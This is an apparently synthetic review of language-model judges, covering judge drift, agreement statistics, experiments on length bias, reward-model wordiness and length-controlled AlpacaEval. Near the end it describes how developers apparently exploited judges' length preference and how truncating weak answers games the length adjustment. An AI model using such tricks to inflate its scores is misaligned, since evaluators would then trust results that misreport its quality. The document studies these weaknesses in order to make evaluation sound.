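# Drift and Length Bias in Language-Model Judges, and Recalibrating Them Against Human Disagreement

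## How a language model scores answers and how its scores can move

A language-model judge is a language model that grades text, usually the output of another model. Developers use judges to compare chatbots, education software uses them to mark student essays, and companies use them to detect drops in quality in live customer conversations. In each case the judge replaces human raters, who are slower and more expensive. Its scores are useful only to the extent that they match the scores those raters would have given, and how well they match can change over time.

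The practice of using language models as judges took its present form in 2023. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 and other models grade chatbot answers and compared the verdicts with human votes. The votes came from MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, and Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors pick the better of two anonymous answers. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of the votes that were not ties, while the experts agreed with one another on 81%.

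### From an answer to a score

A program pastes the user's question, the answer and a rubric (the written criteria and scale levels) into a prompt. The model then writes a verdict, usually a short explanation followed by a grade. A parser (a few lines of code) finds the grade and turns it into a number, and the program averages the numbers. In the MT-Bench prompt for single answers, the criteria are helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and the model must put a rating from 1 to 10 inside double square brackets so that the parser can find it. A chatbot's MT-Bench score is the mean of 160 such ratings, one for each turn of each question.

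Any of these steps can move the result. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) treat the judge as a measurement pipeline that includes the model, the choice of test questions, the prompt, the decoding settings (how much randomness goes into the choice of words), the parser and the averaging. They had pairs of judges, such as Qwen3-1.7B and GLM-5.1, debate a verdict over several rounds, and their parsing code recorded a win for answer A whenever it could not read a first-round verdict. The code did not count these failures, so they could not tell how much of the large shift in verdicts came from the debate. It therefore makes sense to use "judge" for the model together with its prompt, scale, decoding settings and parser.

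A language-model judge can be pointwise or pairwise. Suppose a user asks why ice floats. One chatbot replies, "Ice is less dense than liquid water." Another replies, "Water expands by about 9% as it freezes, so ice is less dense than liquid water and floats." A pointwise judge scores each answer separately and might give the first a 6 and the second an 8. A pairwise judge compares the two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie.

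Pairwise judging scales poorly because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of chatbots. Pointwise judging can miss small differences, and Zheng and colleagues expected its absolute scores to fluctuate more than pairwise verdicts if the judge model changed. Pairwise verdicts can also depend on the order of the answers. When GPT-4 judged pairs of very similar answers in both orders, its verdicts were consistent only 65% of the time. The usual remedy is to run each comparison in both orders and count a win only when the same answer wins both times.

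### A longer answer and a better one

The second reply about ice is longer than the first, but most people would also call it better because it explains why the densities differ, so a judge that picks it has made no mistake. A third reply might read: "Ice is less dense than liquid water. In other words, liquid water is denser than ice, which means that ice has the lower density." This is longer than the first reply but adds no information. A judge that scores it above the first has verbosity bias, or length bias, which is a preference for a longer answer beyond what its content justifies by the human standard.

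Zheng and colleagues built padded answers of this kind. In one, about the central dogma of molecular biology, the padded version listed transcription and translation twice, the second time in other words. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 both chose it and praised its detail, while GPT-4 noticed the redundancy and chose the shorter version. (How often judges fall for padding is a matter for controlled experiments on length.)

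A judge's explanation is a poor guide to whether its preference was justified. When GPT-4 compared two answers on business etiquette in Japan that covered partly different topics, it preferred whichever came first, each time explaining that the winner covered a wider range of topics. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measures verbosity bias as the correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict, but this correlation also reflects cases in which the longer answer was better. Separating bias from justified preference takes either human ratings of the same answers or an experiment that holds the content fixed. The rubric can make this distinction harder to draw. Under the MT-Bench pairwise prompt, the judge must credit depth and level of detail but must not let length influence its verdict.

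### Three causes of judge drift

Judge drift is any change over time in how a judge's scores relate to the human standard. For example, a bank that uses a judge to score every conversation with its support chatbot could encounter drift in three ways.

One Monday the average score on the bank's dashboard drops from 8.2 to 7.6, although the chatbot hasn't changed and customers are asking the same kinds of questions. Over the weekend, the provider of the judge model released a new version under the same name. This is version shift, a change in the judge's model or prompt while the answers stay the same. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) explains that the team may then roll back a product that hasn't gotten worse, or wrongly attribute a real decline to the judge. To find out whether the judge has changed, the team can have it rescore an anchor set, a fixed set of answers with human labels. Norman and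 colleagues warn that hosted models sometimes drift without notice, and they present their own results as a snapshot of March and April 2026.

In stream shift, the judge stays the same but the mix of answers it scores changes, which can change its average error. In tax season, for example, customers ask harder questions and the chatbot's answers become more technical. Suppose the judge scores ordinary answers correctly but scores technical ones a point lower than human graders do. If technical answers grow from 20% of the stream to 60%, its average error goes from −0.2 to −0.6.

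*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) found evidence of such uneven errors when it compared eleven judges with trained human raters on four sets of English essays. The judges were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, Opus 4.5 and 4.6, Haiku 4.5, three Amazon Nova models, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B. On two of the sets, every judge was harsher, relative to the humans, on strong essays than on weak ones. The third set showed no such pattern, and the fourth showed the reverse, so the direction is hard to predict. Pairwise judges can also have uneven errors. In the 2023 data, GPT-4's agreement with humans rose from 70% for closely matched chatbots to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. An agreement rate measured in a year when the chatbots were unequal will therefore overstate how well the same judge does once they are closely matched.

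In the third case, called criteria drift, the human standard changes. After reading a few hundred conversations, the bank's managers decide that an answer about a form is no good unless it links to the form. The judge and the answers haven't changed, but scores that matched the managers' view in spring no longer match it in autumn. In a study of EvalGen, a tool for building judges, people changed their criteria while they were grading.

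If the chatbot's answers get worse and the judge's scores fall by as much as human scores would, the judge has not drifted. A falling average alone is not enough to distinguish this case from the others.

### Six measures of agreement

The common statistics for comparing a judge with people measure different things. The table shows two judges' scores for the same five answers, on a scale from 1 to 10 where 6 is a pass. We assume that Judge A's scores equal the human scores.

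| | Judge A (same as the human scores) | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 9 | 8 |
| Answer 2 | 7 | 6 |
| Answer 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Answer 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Answer 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Average | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Passes | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Judge B ranks the answers correctly but scores each one a point too low. A rater's systematic tendency to score below a reference is called severity.

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. It is 0% for the exact scores in the table and 80% for pass or fail. It does not account for chance agreement or for which items the raters disagree on. The judge in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) labelled all 105 responses it checked as faithful descriptions. It matched the authors' own labels on 102 of them but missed all three inaccurate ones.

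Cohen's kappa corrects for luck. With *p*ₒ for the observed agreement and *p*ₑ for the agreement expected if each rater kept the same mix of labels but handed them out at random, the formula is

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The judge that called everything faithful gets 0. *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) works through a less extreme case. Out of 100 checks of whether an answer meets a criterion, the human marks 10 as met, and the judge marks 5 of those 10 and no others. They agree on 95% of the checks. Chance alone would give an agreement of 0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.86, so kappa is 0.09 / 0.14, or 0.64.

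Kappa doesn't reflect the direction of the errors. If the judge marks 10 checks as met and the human marks only 5 of them as met, the judge is now too lenient instead of too strict, but kappa is still 0.64. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore recommend printing the full table of counts. Also, when nearly every item has the same label, chance agreement approaches 1, and a few disagreements can push kappa to zero or below. Safety ratings often follow this pattern. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), a panel of judges that included a Claude Haiku model gave the same dominant label, such as "safe", so consistently that raw agreement was high but not very informative.

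The treatment of ties can matter as much as the choice of statistic. GPT-4's 85% agreement with experts in 2023 excludes ties; with ties and inconsistent verdicts included, it was 66%. Ties probably also affect a headline result of Norman and colleagues, who report that Gemini 3.1 Pro matched human labels on 84.9% of MT-Bench comparisons but had a kappa of only 0.51. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but their chance rate of one in three would give a kappa of about 0.77. Their percentage excludes ties and their kappa appears to include them, which would explain much of the remaining gap between 0.77 and 0.51.

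Plain kappa treats a 9 against an 8 as the same disagreement as a 9 against a 2. Quadratically weighted kappa (QWK), the usual statistic in essay scoring, penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the average squared difference between the paired scores to the average squared difference if the scores were paired at random. For Judges A and B these averages are 1 and 9, so QWK is 1 − 1/9, or 0.89. A third judge that gave 8, 8, 6, 4 and 4 would also get 0.89, even though its mean score would be exactly right. QWK therefore falls when a judge is severe, but it doesn't show whether severity or scatter caused the fall.

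Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and the user chooses how to measure the distance between two scores. With squared differences, alpha for the table is again 0.89. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, which is why *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) prefers it to QWK for a group of essay raters. The paper also notes that alpha is sensitive to unbalanced data and harder to interpret. Because alpha is a single figure for the whole group, it does not show which rater disagrees with the others.

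Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. It doesn't change if you add a constant to one set or multiply it by a positive number. Kendall's tau uses only the order of the scores. It is the share of answer pairs that the two raters order alike minus the share they order differently. In the table, both judges order all ten pairs the same way, so tau is 1. The Pearson correlation is also 1. James (2026) writes in *Counting on Consensus* that two raters can be "perfectly correlated yet systematically offset". When the labels are only pass or fail, Pearson and the usual tie-corrected form of tau are equal, so reporting both adds no evidence.

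### What "calibrated" means

Calibration here refers to how closely a judge's scores match the human standard, and how close the match has to be depends on how the scores are used. In machine learning the word often refers to confidence instead, so that a calibrated model is right 80% of the time when it is 80% sure.

For ranking, only the order of the scores matters, so Judge B is as good as Judge A as long as one judge scores all the contestants. If a team scored its old chatbot with Judge A and its new one with Judge B, the new one would lose by a point even if the answers were identical. A simple correction can repair a difference in level between two judges but not a difference in order, so it helps to know which they have. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, checks this by comparing alpha with a rank correlation for three judges, GPT-4o Mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral-Large-3.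 The two statistics were nearly identical, which indicated that the judges' disagreements were not merely differences in level. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) distinguishes three ways a version change can damage a judge's scores: a shift in level, a change in order, and a loss of resolution, where nearly every answer gets the same score. Calibration can correct only the shift in level.

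When there is a pass mark, the judge has to put each answer on the right side of it, so its scores must be at the right level near the mark, however well it does elsewhere. Judge B fails Answer 3, which the human graders pass. If many answers are close to the mark, a small offset can put many of them on the wrong side. Sunkavalli set a pass mark of 600 on a Brazilian essay scale that runs to 1,000, and found that 56% of all the essays passed under the human reference but failed under the Amazon Nova Lite judge. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, therefore reports the average size of the judge's error and the kappa for pass or fail at the official threshold alongside its correlations.

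When a judge is used to track an average over time, its offset can be wrong as long as it stays the same. If the chatbot improves by half a point, Judge B's average also rises by half a point. A company that wants to publish the level itself also needs the offset to be right. The trend becomes unreliable when the offset changes, either because the judge has a new version or because of a change in the stream of answers being scored. When Sunkavalli compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 on the same Brazilian essays, the newer judge's average was 133 points lower, so a school that switched from the older judge to the newer one between terms would have seen its students' writing appear to get much worse.

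## Experiments that change length and hold content fixed

A judge that usually picks the longer answer may be right to do so, because longer answers are often better. Its length bias can even be larger on pairs where it picks the longer answer less often. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, ran GPT-4o-mini on LLMBar, a benchmark of 419 answer pairs with human labels for the better answer. On the ordinary pairs, the judge picked the longer answer 55% of the time, and the human labels favoured it 56% of the time. On one adversarial subset, where the worse answer looks attractive, the judge picked the longer answer 40% of the time, although it was the better one in only 13% of those pairs.

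Collecting more verdicts doesn't solve this. Xu and colleagues write the probability that a judge prefers answer *a*, shown first, to answer *b* as

σ(θₐ − θ_b + c(xₐ − x_b) + κ).

Here θ is an answer's quality, *x* is its length (or a marker for whether it is wordy), *c* is the judge's length bias and κ is its preference for the first answer. The logistic function σ turns the sum into a probability. Adding δ*x* to every answer's quality and subtracting δ from the bias leaves every probability unchanged. A judge that favors longer answers when all are equally good therefore gives the same verdict probabilities as an unbiased judge whose answers improve with length. Xu and colleagues checked this on 48 sets of comparisons by small open-weight judges, including Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. The data contained no information about *c*, even with 26 times as many comparisons.

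Showing the judge the same content at two lengths separates length bias from quality, because the quality terms cancel. The length bias and the judge's preference for the first position remain, and swapping the order can isolate the position preference.

### Padding, expansion and truncation

Researchers change length in three main ways. Neutral padding adds text with no new information, such as filler or a repeated sentence. Expansion rewords the answer at greater length without adding facts. Truncation cuts a complete answer short, so the longer version is the better answer.

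The usual method of lengthening answers comes from *Justice or Prejudice?*, in which Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a test suite called CALM. They told a language model to lengthen the worse of two answers while staying within the scope of the original, then checked whether the judge changed its verdict. In one example, the model turned a three-line calculation of a dot product into a chatty account of the same steps.

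The table shows what different kinds of judge would do.

| Judge | Padding or expansion | Truncation |
|---|---|---|
| Driven by length | Picks the longer answer | Picks the complete answer |
| Driven by quality | Declares a tie or picks the shorter answer | Picks the complete answer |
| Driven by brevity | Picks the shorter answer | Picks the truncated answer |
| Unable to tell the answers apart | Shows no preference | Shows no preference |

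Truncation can't reveal a bias towards length, because a judge that favors longer answers passes the test. It is useful for checking whether a judge that rejected the expansions simply prefers short answers.

The result also depends on which answer the experimenter lengthens. A judge that penalises extra words looks robust when the worse answer is lengthened, because its verdict stays correct, but the same penalty can make it choose the wrong answer when the better one is longer. CALM lengthened only the worse answer, so Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested both cases.

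The rewriting may also make the answer worse, in which case the judge is correct to mark it down, so people have to check the rewritten answers. For *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), six computer science graduate students compared 250 answers with their wordier versions. Three students rated each pair on five-point scales.

### Five judges from 2025

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, combined expansion with truncation and then tried to remove the bias by changing the prompt. The judges, run between April and June 2025, were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 (the version of 14 May 2025), GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. The names for GPT-4o and the two Gemini models pointed to whatever version the provider was serving at the time, so the exact versions tested are uncertain.

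For the expansion test, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 50 questions on mathematics, coding, creative writing, factual knowledge and instruction following, then expanded each answer without adding facts. The short versions averaged 64 words and the expanded ones 178. Judges could declare a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, so an unbiased judge scores 0. For the truncation test, Soumik shortened 25 thorough answers from an average of 485 words to 182, always cutting at the end of a sentence.

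The table gives the expansion score under three prompts. The plain prompt asks for a verdict with reasons. The step-by-step prompt requires an explicit analysis first. The combined method keeps the step-by-step analysis, adds scores on five criteria, runs the comparison in both orders and records a tie if the verdicts differ. The last column gives the share of truncation pairs in which the judge, under the plain prompt, chose the complete answer.

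| Judge | Plain | Step by step | Combined | Truncation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 1.00 |

Under the plain prompt, Llama and Gemini Pro clearly favoured the longer answer. The other scores are less certain because, with 50 pairs and few ties, the margin of error is about ±0.27. Gemini Flash's score is borderline. Claude's score of −0.12 means it chose the shorter answer six more times than the longer one, which could easily be chance. Its perfect truncation accuracy at least rules out a general preference for short answers.

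Another flaw in the materials is that 16 of the 50 "expansions" came out shorter than the originals. Soumik kept these pairs and scored them by actual length, so the longer answer in them is the original rather than the one meant to contain filler. The corrected scores in the table contradict one of the paper's four main claims, that every judge preferred the shorter answer on the expansion pairs.

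The prompt remedies mostly made length bias worse. Of the ten scores under the two elaborate prompts, eight are higher than under the plain prompt, one is the same and one is lower. GPT-4o changed the most, going from neutral to a clear preference for the longer answer. This is surprising for the combined method, which records a tie whenever the two orders disagree and so should pull the score towards zero. Soumik suggests that an elaborate prompt may lead the judge to see the longer answer as more thorough. The criteria may contribute, since they include completeness and depth of reasoning.

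The same combined method raised agreement with people on 400 MT-Bench comparisons from 58% to 69.5% for Claude Sonnet 4, from 63.5% to 71% for Gemini Flash and from 65% to 69.5% for Llama. Agreement hardly changed for Gemini Pro and GPT-4o. A team that checked only the agreement rate would conclude that the new prompt was an improvement and miss the increase in length bias.

Swapping the order of the answers, the standard remedy for position bias, doesn't reliably reduce length bias either. In Soumik's tests it moved the expansion score by at most 0.16 in either direction. Xu and colleagues had five judges with a length bias pick the best five of 30 answers. Taking a majority vote over both orders left the share of correct picks unchanged at 61%.

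### Summaries cut to the same length

An experimenter can also force all answers to the same length instead of lengthening them. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) did this with summaries of 200 science articles from *The Guardian*. Four open-weight models wrote the summaries, and GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, GPT-OSS-120b and DeepSeek-V3.1 compared them in pairs.

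With the first drafts, the longer summary won about 74% of decided pairs, although winners averaged only 13 or 14 words longer than losers. The correlation between length difference and verdict was about 0.25.

The target length was a tenth of the article, give or take 10%. When asked for this length, GPT-OSS-120b hit the target in 60% of its first drafts and GLM-4.5-Air in 7%. So a program counted the words and sent each summary back with the size of the error until it met the target. Only 4 of the 800 summaries missed the target after 100 attempts.

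When the judges compared the new summaries, the longer one won about 57% of decided pairs (55% to 59% across the four judges). Winners were now about one word longer on average. The correlation fell only to 0.16, but correlation doesn't depend on the absolute size of the length gaps, so it can persist even when they shrink to a word or two. The remaining preference may have little to do with length. If one model wrote better summaries and also tended to write near the maximum permitted length, the longer summary would win slightly more often even if the judges ignored length.

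This experiment controls length but doesn't hold content fixed. A summary that loses 14 words may also lose a fact, so the drop from 74% to 57% combines the effects of length and content. The experiment also had no human ratings, and readers might have preferred many of the longer drafts too.

When the two summaries were equal in length and the judges had to pick a winner, reversing the order of the summaries reversed the verdict in 24% of pairs for the most consistent judge, GPT-OSS-120b, and 53% for the least consistent, DeepSeek-V3.1. The judges seem to have been relying on length to decide many comparisons that were otherwise close.

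### How much length people like

A study can't measure verbosity bias in natural answers without human ratings. *MTalk-Bench* (Du, Huang et al., 2025) collected verdicts from people and model judges on spoken conversations with chatbots. People chose the longer reply 56.5% of the time and the shorter one 43.5%, a gap of 12.9 points before rounding. The gap was 17.3 points for Qwen-Omni-Turbo, 14.2 for GPT-4o Realtime and 4.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

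Du and colleagues contrast a figure of 17.3 from one of three judges with the human 12.9 as evidence that judges overvalue length. Even that difference could be chance, because the 95% interval for the judge's share of longer picks (56.7% to 60.6%) overlaps the human one (53.6% to 59.3%). Gemini differs most clearly from people, and it favors length less than they do.

*PRIMEAPE* (November 2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, found a larger excess. GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers by 11.3 points more than human annotators did and Llama 3.3 70B by 9.9 points more, while Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini favoured them by about 2 points less. When annotators called a tie and the judge didn't, the judge picked the longer answer 69% of the time, averaged over the benchmark's judges. That share ranged from 54% in Yoruba to 79% in Spanish, so the bias measured in one language doesn't reliably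 predict the bias in another.

### Where the preference comes from

One possible cause of length bias is that people also favor longer answers. Developers train language models on human choices between answers, and if people usually choose the longer one, a model can learn to treat length as a sign of quality.

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) provides older evidence on this point. The study used AlpacaEval, in which a judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with fixed reference answers. A model's win rate is the share of instructions on which the judge prefers its answer. GPT-4 Preview (November 2023) wrote the reference answers and served as the judge. Hu and colleagues then had it write concise and detailed answers to compete with its ordinary ones.

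Human raters preferred the detailed answers 62% of the time and the concise ones 11% of the time, compared with 66% and 16% for the judge. The judge's rates were a few points higher for both sets, so its preference for detail on these answers largely matched that of the human raters. Copying human preferences can't fully explain every judge's behaviour, though. GPT-4o-mini's 11-point excess in *PRIMEAPE* suggests that some models overgeneralise, applying a rule of thumb that usually works to cases where people see no difference.

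#### Reward models

The second candidate is the reward model, a language model that outputs a single score for an answer. Developers train it on human choices and then use it to train chatbots, including the ones that later serve as judges, so the judges could inherit a length bias from it.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer (184 words on average), a correct answer (171 words) and a wordy version of the correct answer (477 words). A reward model that scores answers on correctness should rate the correct answer above the wrong one equally often in either version.

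Length affected the judgments of all five models. The oldest, built on DeBERTa, usually chose the correct answer when that answer was wordy, but did no better than chance when it was concise. Several of the newer models, from the Skywork and Allen AI families, had the opposite bias and marked down wordy answers, sometimes so much that a concise wrong answer beat a wordy correct one. Their developers had selected the training data to remove a preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

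Fein and colleagues could reduce the bias without retraining. They took the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes before the final score) for wordy and for concise correct answers, and subtracted one average from the other. Scaled to length 1, the result is a direction **p** that represents wordiness. They then removed that component from the activations **h** of every new answer:

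**h**′ = **h** − (**p** · **h**) **p**.

On a separate benchmark, the correlation between the DeBERTa model's scores and answer length fell from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy across the five models fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. This is good evidence that these models encode length largely separately from quality. The method requires access to a model's activations, so teams that can use their judge only through a provider's API can't apply it.

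It is less certain whether judges inherit their bias from reward models. A direct test would require training one judge with a length-biased reward model and another without, which none of these experiments does. Reward models and judges from the same period can also differ in their length bias. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), Llama, Gemma and Qwen judges favoured longer answers by 9.1, 11.2 and 5.9 points, while a Skywork reward model showed no significant preference.

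Hu and colleagues also reported that ten reward models all gave detailed answers the highest scores and concise ones the lowest. They call this length bias, but the detailed answers contained more information, so the ranking may have been right.

#### Information or length

The third explanation is that judges respond to the information in an answer, and length matters mainly because longer answers contain more of it. Hu and colleagues split quality into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers properties such as correctness, consistency and the absence of abuse, and doesn't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which they measure by conditional entropy, roughly how unpredictable the text is given the question.

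To vary desirability alone, the researchers kept the entropy roughly constant. One set of answers repeated GPT-4's original text three times, which made them much longer without adding information. Their win rate fell below the 50% that the originals would get. Long answers full of loosely related detail also lost, while answers written to be logical did better than the originals. These results show that the late 2023 version of GPT-4 didn't judge answers by length alone. To vary information, the researchers used the concise and detailed answers described above.

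Newer evidence complicates this account. Xu and colleagues built pairs of answers with equal content, except that one had an extra clause that sounded authoritative but added nothing. GPT-4o-mini chose the longer answer every time, but it preferred the shorter one when the extra text was obvious filler. It responded to text that seemed informative, which entropy can't distinguish from useful content. A judge can therefore pass a test that uses crude padding and still favor longer answers when the padding is more plausible.

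Hu and colleagues used their account to design AdapAlpaca, a version of AlpacaEval that matches the lengths of the two answers. It has five sets of reference answers, from under 200 words to 800–1,000 words, and compares each answer with a reference in the same range. Telling GPT-4 to be detailed, relevant and logical raised its win rate from 50% to 70% on AlpacaEval, but with the same prompt it won only 58% of comparisons on AdapAlpaca. The judge's win rates on AdapAlpaca were within about one percentage point of the human ones for concise, detailed and enhanced answers. However, matching lengths also removes the credit a model deserves when its answers need to be longer.

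The same comparison can show how much of the gain from preference training is due to length. Hu and colleagues compared TÜLU 2, an open model in three sizes, before and after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. DPO lengthened the answers by about 80 words.

| Size of TÜLU 2 | Gain on AlpacaEval | Gain on AdapAlpaca |
|---|---|---|
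| 7B | 4.7 points | 3.2 points |
| 13B | 6.5 points | 5.1 points |
| 70B | 8.3 points | 7.0 points |

If we take the difference between the columns as the effect of length, then length accounted for about a third of the smallest model's gain and a sixth of the largest model's. By this measure, most of the improvement was real. These estimates are rough because the two benchmarks use different reference answers.

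### Judges released in 2026

The newest judges tested penalize extra words, which older judges rewarded. In October 2026, Lukassen and colleagues ran the CALM test on GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, along with two judges from the original study, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They used 500 pairs of correct answers to mathematics and science questions, with one answer in each pair clearer than the other.

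Judges sometimes change their verdict when they see the same prompt twice, so Lukassen and colleagues subtracted the rate of these changes from the rate after lengthening. If 2% of verdicts change on repetition and 20% change after lengthening, the excess is 18 percentage points. They counted a bias only when the excess was clearly above 5 points.

When the better answer was the wordy one, all five of the 2026 judges crossed that threshold because they penalized the extra words, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded them. Every judge's prompt included an instruction to ignore length, which evidently prevented neither reaction.

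The penalty may not be a mistake. The better answer in each pair was better because it was clearer, and filler can make an answer less clear. Lukassen and colleagues collected no human ratings of the lengthened answers, so we don't know whether human readers would also have switched to the other answer. The result does rule out a simple preference for longer answers in these five judges on this kind of question.

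The elaboration test gave more mixed results. Xu and colleagues ran it on fifteen judges, using answers made of true and false statements, some with empty but authoritative-sounding clauses added. The table shows the estimated effect of those clauses on the preferences of some of the judges. Positive values mean a preference for the elaborated answer. The values are best read as a ranking, because their sizes depend partly on assumptions in the model used to estimate them.

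| Judge | Pull of empty elaboration |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | +1.32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +0.98 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | +0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.46 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +0.05 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.50 |

For the judges at the top, the bias was strong enough to change which answers won. GPT-4o-mini found only 56% of the five best answers, and more comparisons didn't help. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 found all five, but Opus judged only one set of 30 answers, which is too little to show that it has no bias.

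The bias has therefore shrunk or reversed in the strongest recent judges, but it remains large in several cheap ones, which teams tend to choose for large volumes of answers. The direction can differ even between models from the same company, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. Lukassen and colleagues tested their 2026 judges on wordy versions of correct answers to questions with a definite solution. It is still unknown how those judges treat wordy answers to open-ended questions, or the empty but authoritative-sounding detail that GPT-4o-mini preferred every time.

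## Estimating the effect of length from leaderboard and benchmark data

A leaderboard operator with a hundred thousand finished verdicts can estimate how the verdicts vary with length, then calculate what the scores would have been if the lengths had been equal. This avoids rewriting every answer at a second length, which isn't feasible at that scale, but it requires an assumption about how quality varies with length.

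### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

The best-known adjustment dates from 2024. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, worked with the AlpacaEval leaderboard, where GPT-4 Preview (November 2023) compared the answers of more than 120 models with its own. Developers could raise a model's score by making it wordier. Dubois and colleagues therefore asked what each model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline answers. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

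P(*m* wins) = σ[(θₘ − θ_b) + φ tanh(Δ/*s*) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) γₓ]

The first term is the difference in general strength between the model *m* and the baseline *b*. The second term accounts for length, where Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, *s* is the standard deviation of such differences, and φ is how strongly the verdicts on this model depend on length. Because tanh levels off at 1, the tenth extra paragraph counts less than the first. In the third term, γₓ is the difficulty of instruction *x* for the baseline, and the ψ values allow that difficulty to matter more for some models than for others.

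When two answers have the same length, Δ is 0 and the length term disappears. The adjusted win rate is therefore the average, over all 805 instructions, of

σ[(θₘ − θ_b) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) γₓ].

Suppose a model has a quality term of 0.2 and an instruction term of 0, its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and φ is 0.8. The length term is then 0.8 × tanh(1), or 0.61. The sum of the three terms is 0.81, which the logistic function converts to a win rate of 69%. Without the length term, the sum is 0.2 and the win rate is 55%. If the answer were two standard deviations longer than the baseline's, the length term would rise only to 0.77.

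Dubois and colleagues estimated φ separately for each model, so that a new entry wouldn't change the old scores. If a model wins more often on instructions where it writes more than the baseline, the regression attributes the extra wins to length. Xu and colleagues showed that verdicts alone can't distinguish a length bias from quality that rises with length. The regression resolves this by assuming that, after accounting for the instruction's difficulty, a model's longer answers are no better than its shorter ones.

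To test the adjustment, the researchers told several models either to give as much detail as possible or to be as concise as they could without leaving out necessary information. The table shows the win rates in per cent for four of them.

| Model | Win rate | Concise | Standard | Verbose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Preview | Raw | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |
| GPT-4 Preview | Adjusted | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
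| Mixtral 8x7B | Raw | 13.7 | 18.3 | 24.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Adjusted | 23.0 | 23.7 | 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | Raw | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 |
| Claude 2.1 | Adjusted | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Raw | 7.4 | 9.2 | 12.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Adjusted | 15.8 | 19.3 | 22.0 |

The adjustment reduced the range for GPT-4 Preview from 41 points to 10 and almost eliminated it for Mixtral. Claude 2.1 could still gain 12 points by switching from concise to verbose answers, down from 15.

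On the leaderboard, the June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers averaged 1,140 characters, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places. A Mistral model tuned by the company Snorkel, with answers of 2,616 characters, fell from 34.9% to 30.0% and lost eight places. Most of the models that fell furthest were open models trained on preferences, which fits the suspicion that their developers had exploited the judge's length bias.

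The adjustment also created a new way to cheat. A developer can cut a model's weak answers to a few characters and leave the strong ones unchanged. The losses then all occur on short answers, so the regression attributes them to length and discounts them. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% and the adjusted rate was 25.9%. They added a penalty on large values of φ, which lowered the adjusted rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

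The main evidence for the adjusted scores is that they agree more closely with human votes. Across 38 models, the adjustment raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, although the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). The improvement looks smaller in later data. When *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with the August 2024 Arena ranking, which included more models, the correlation rose only from 0.944 to 0.953.

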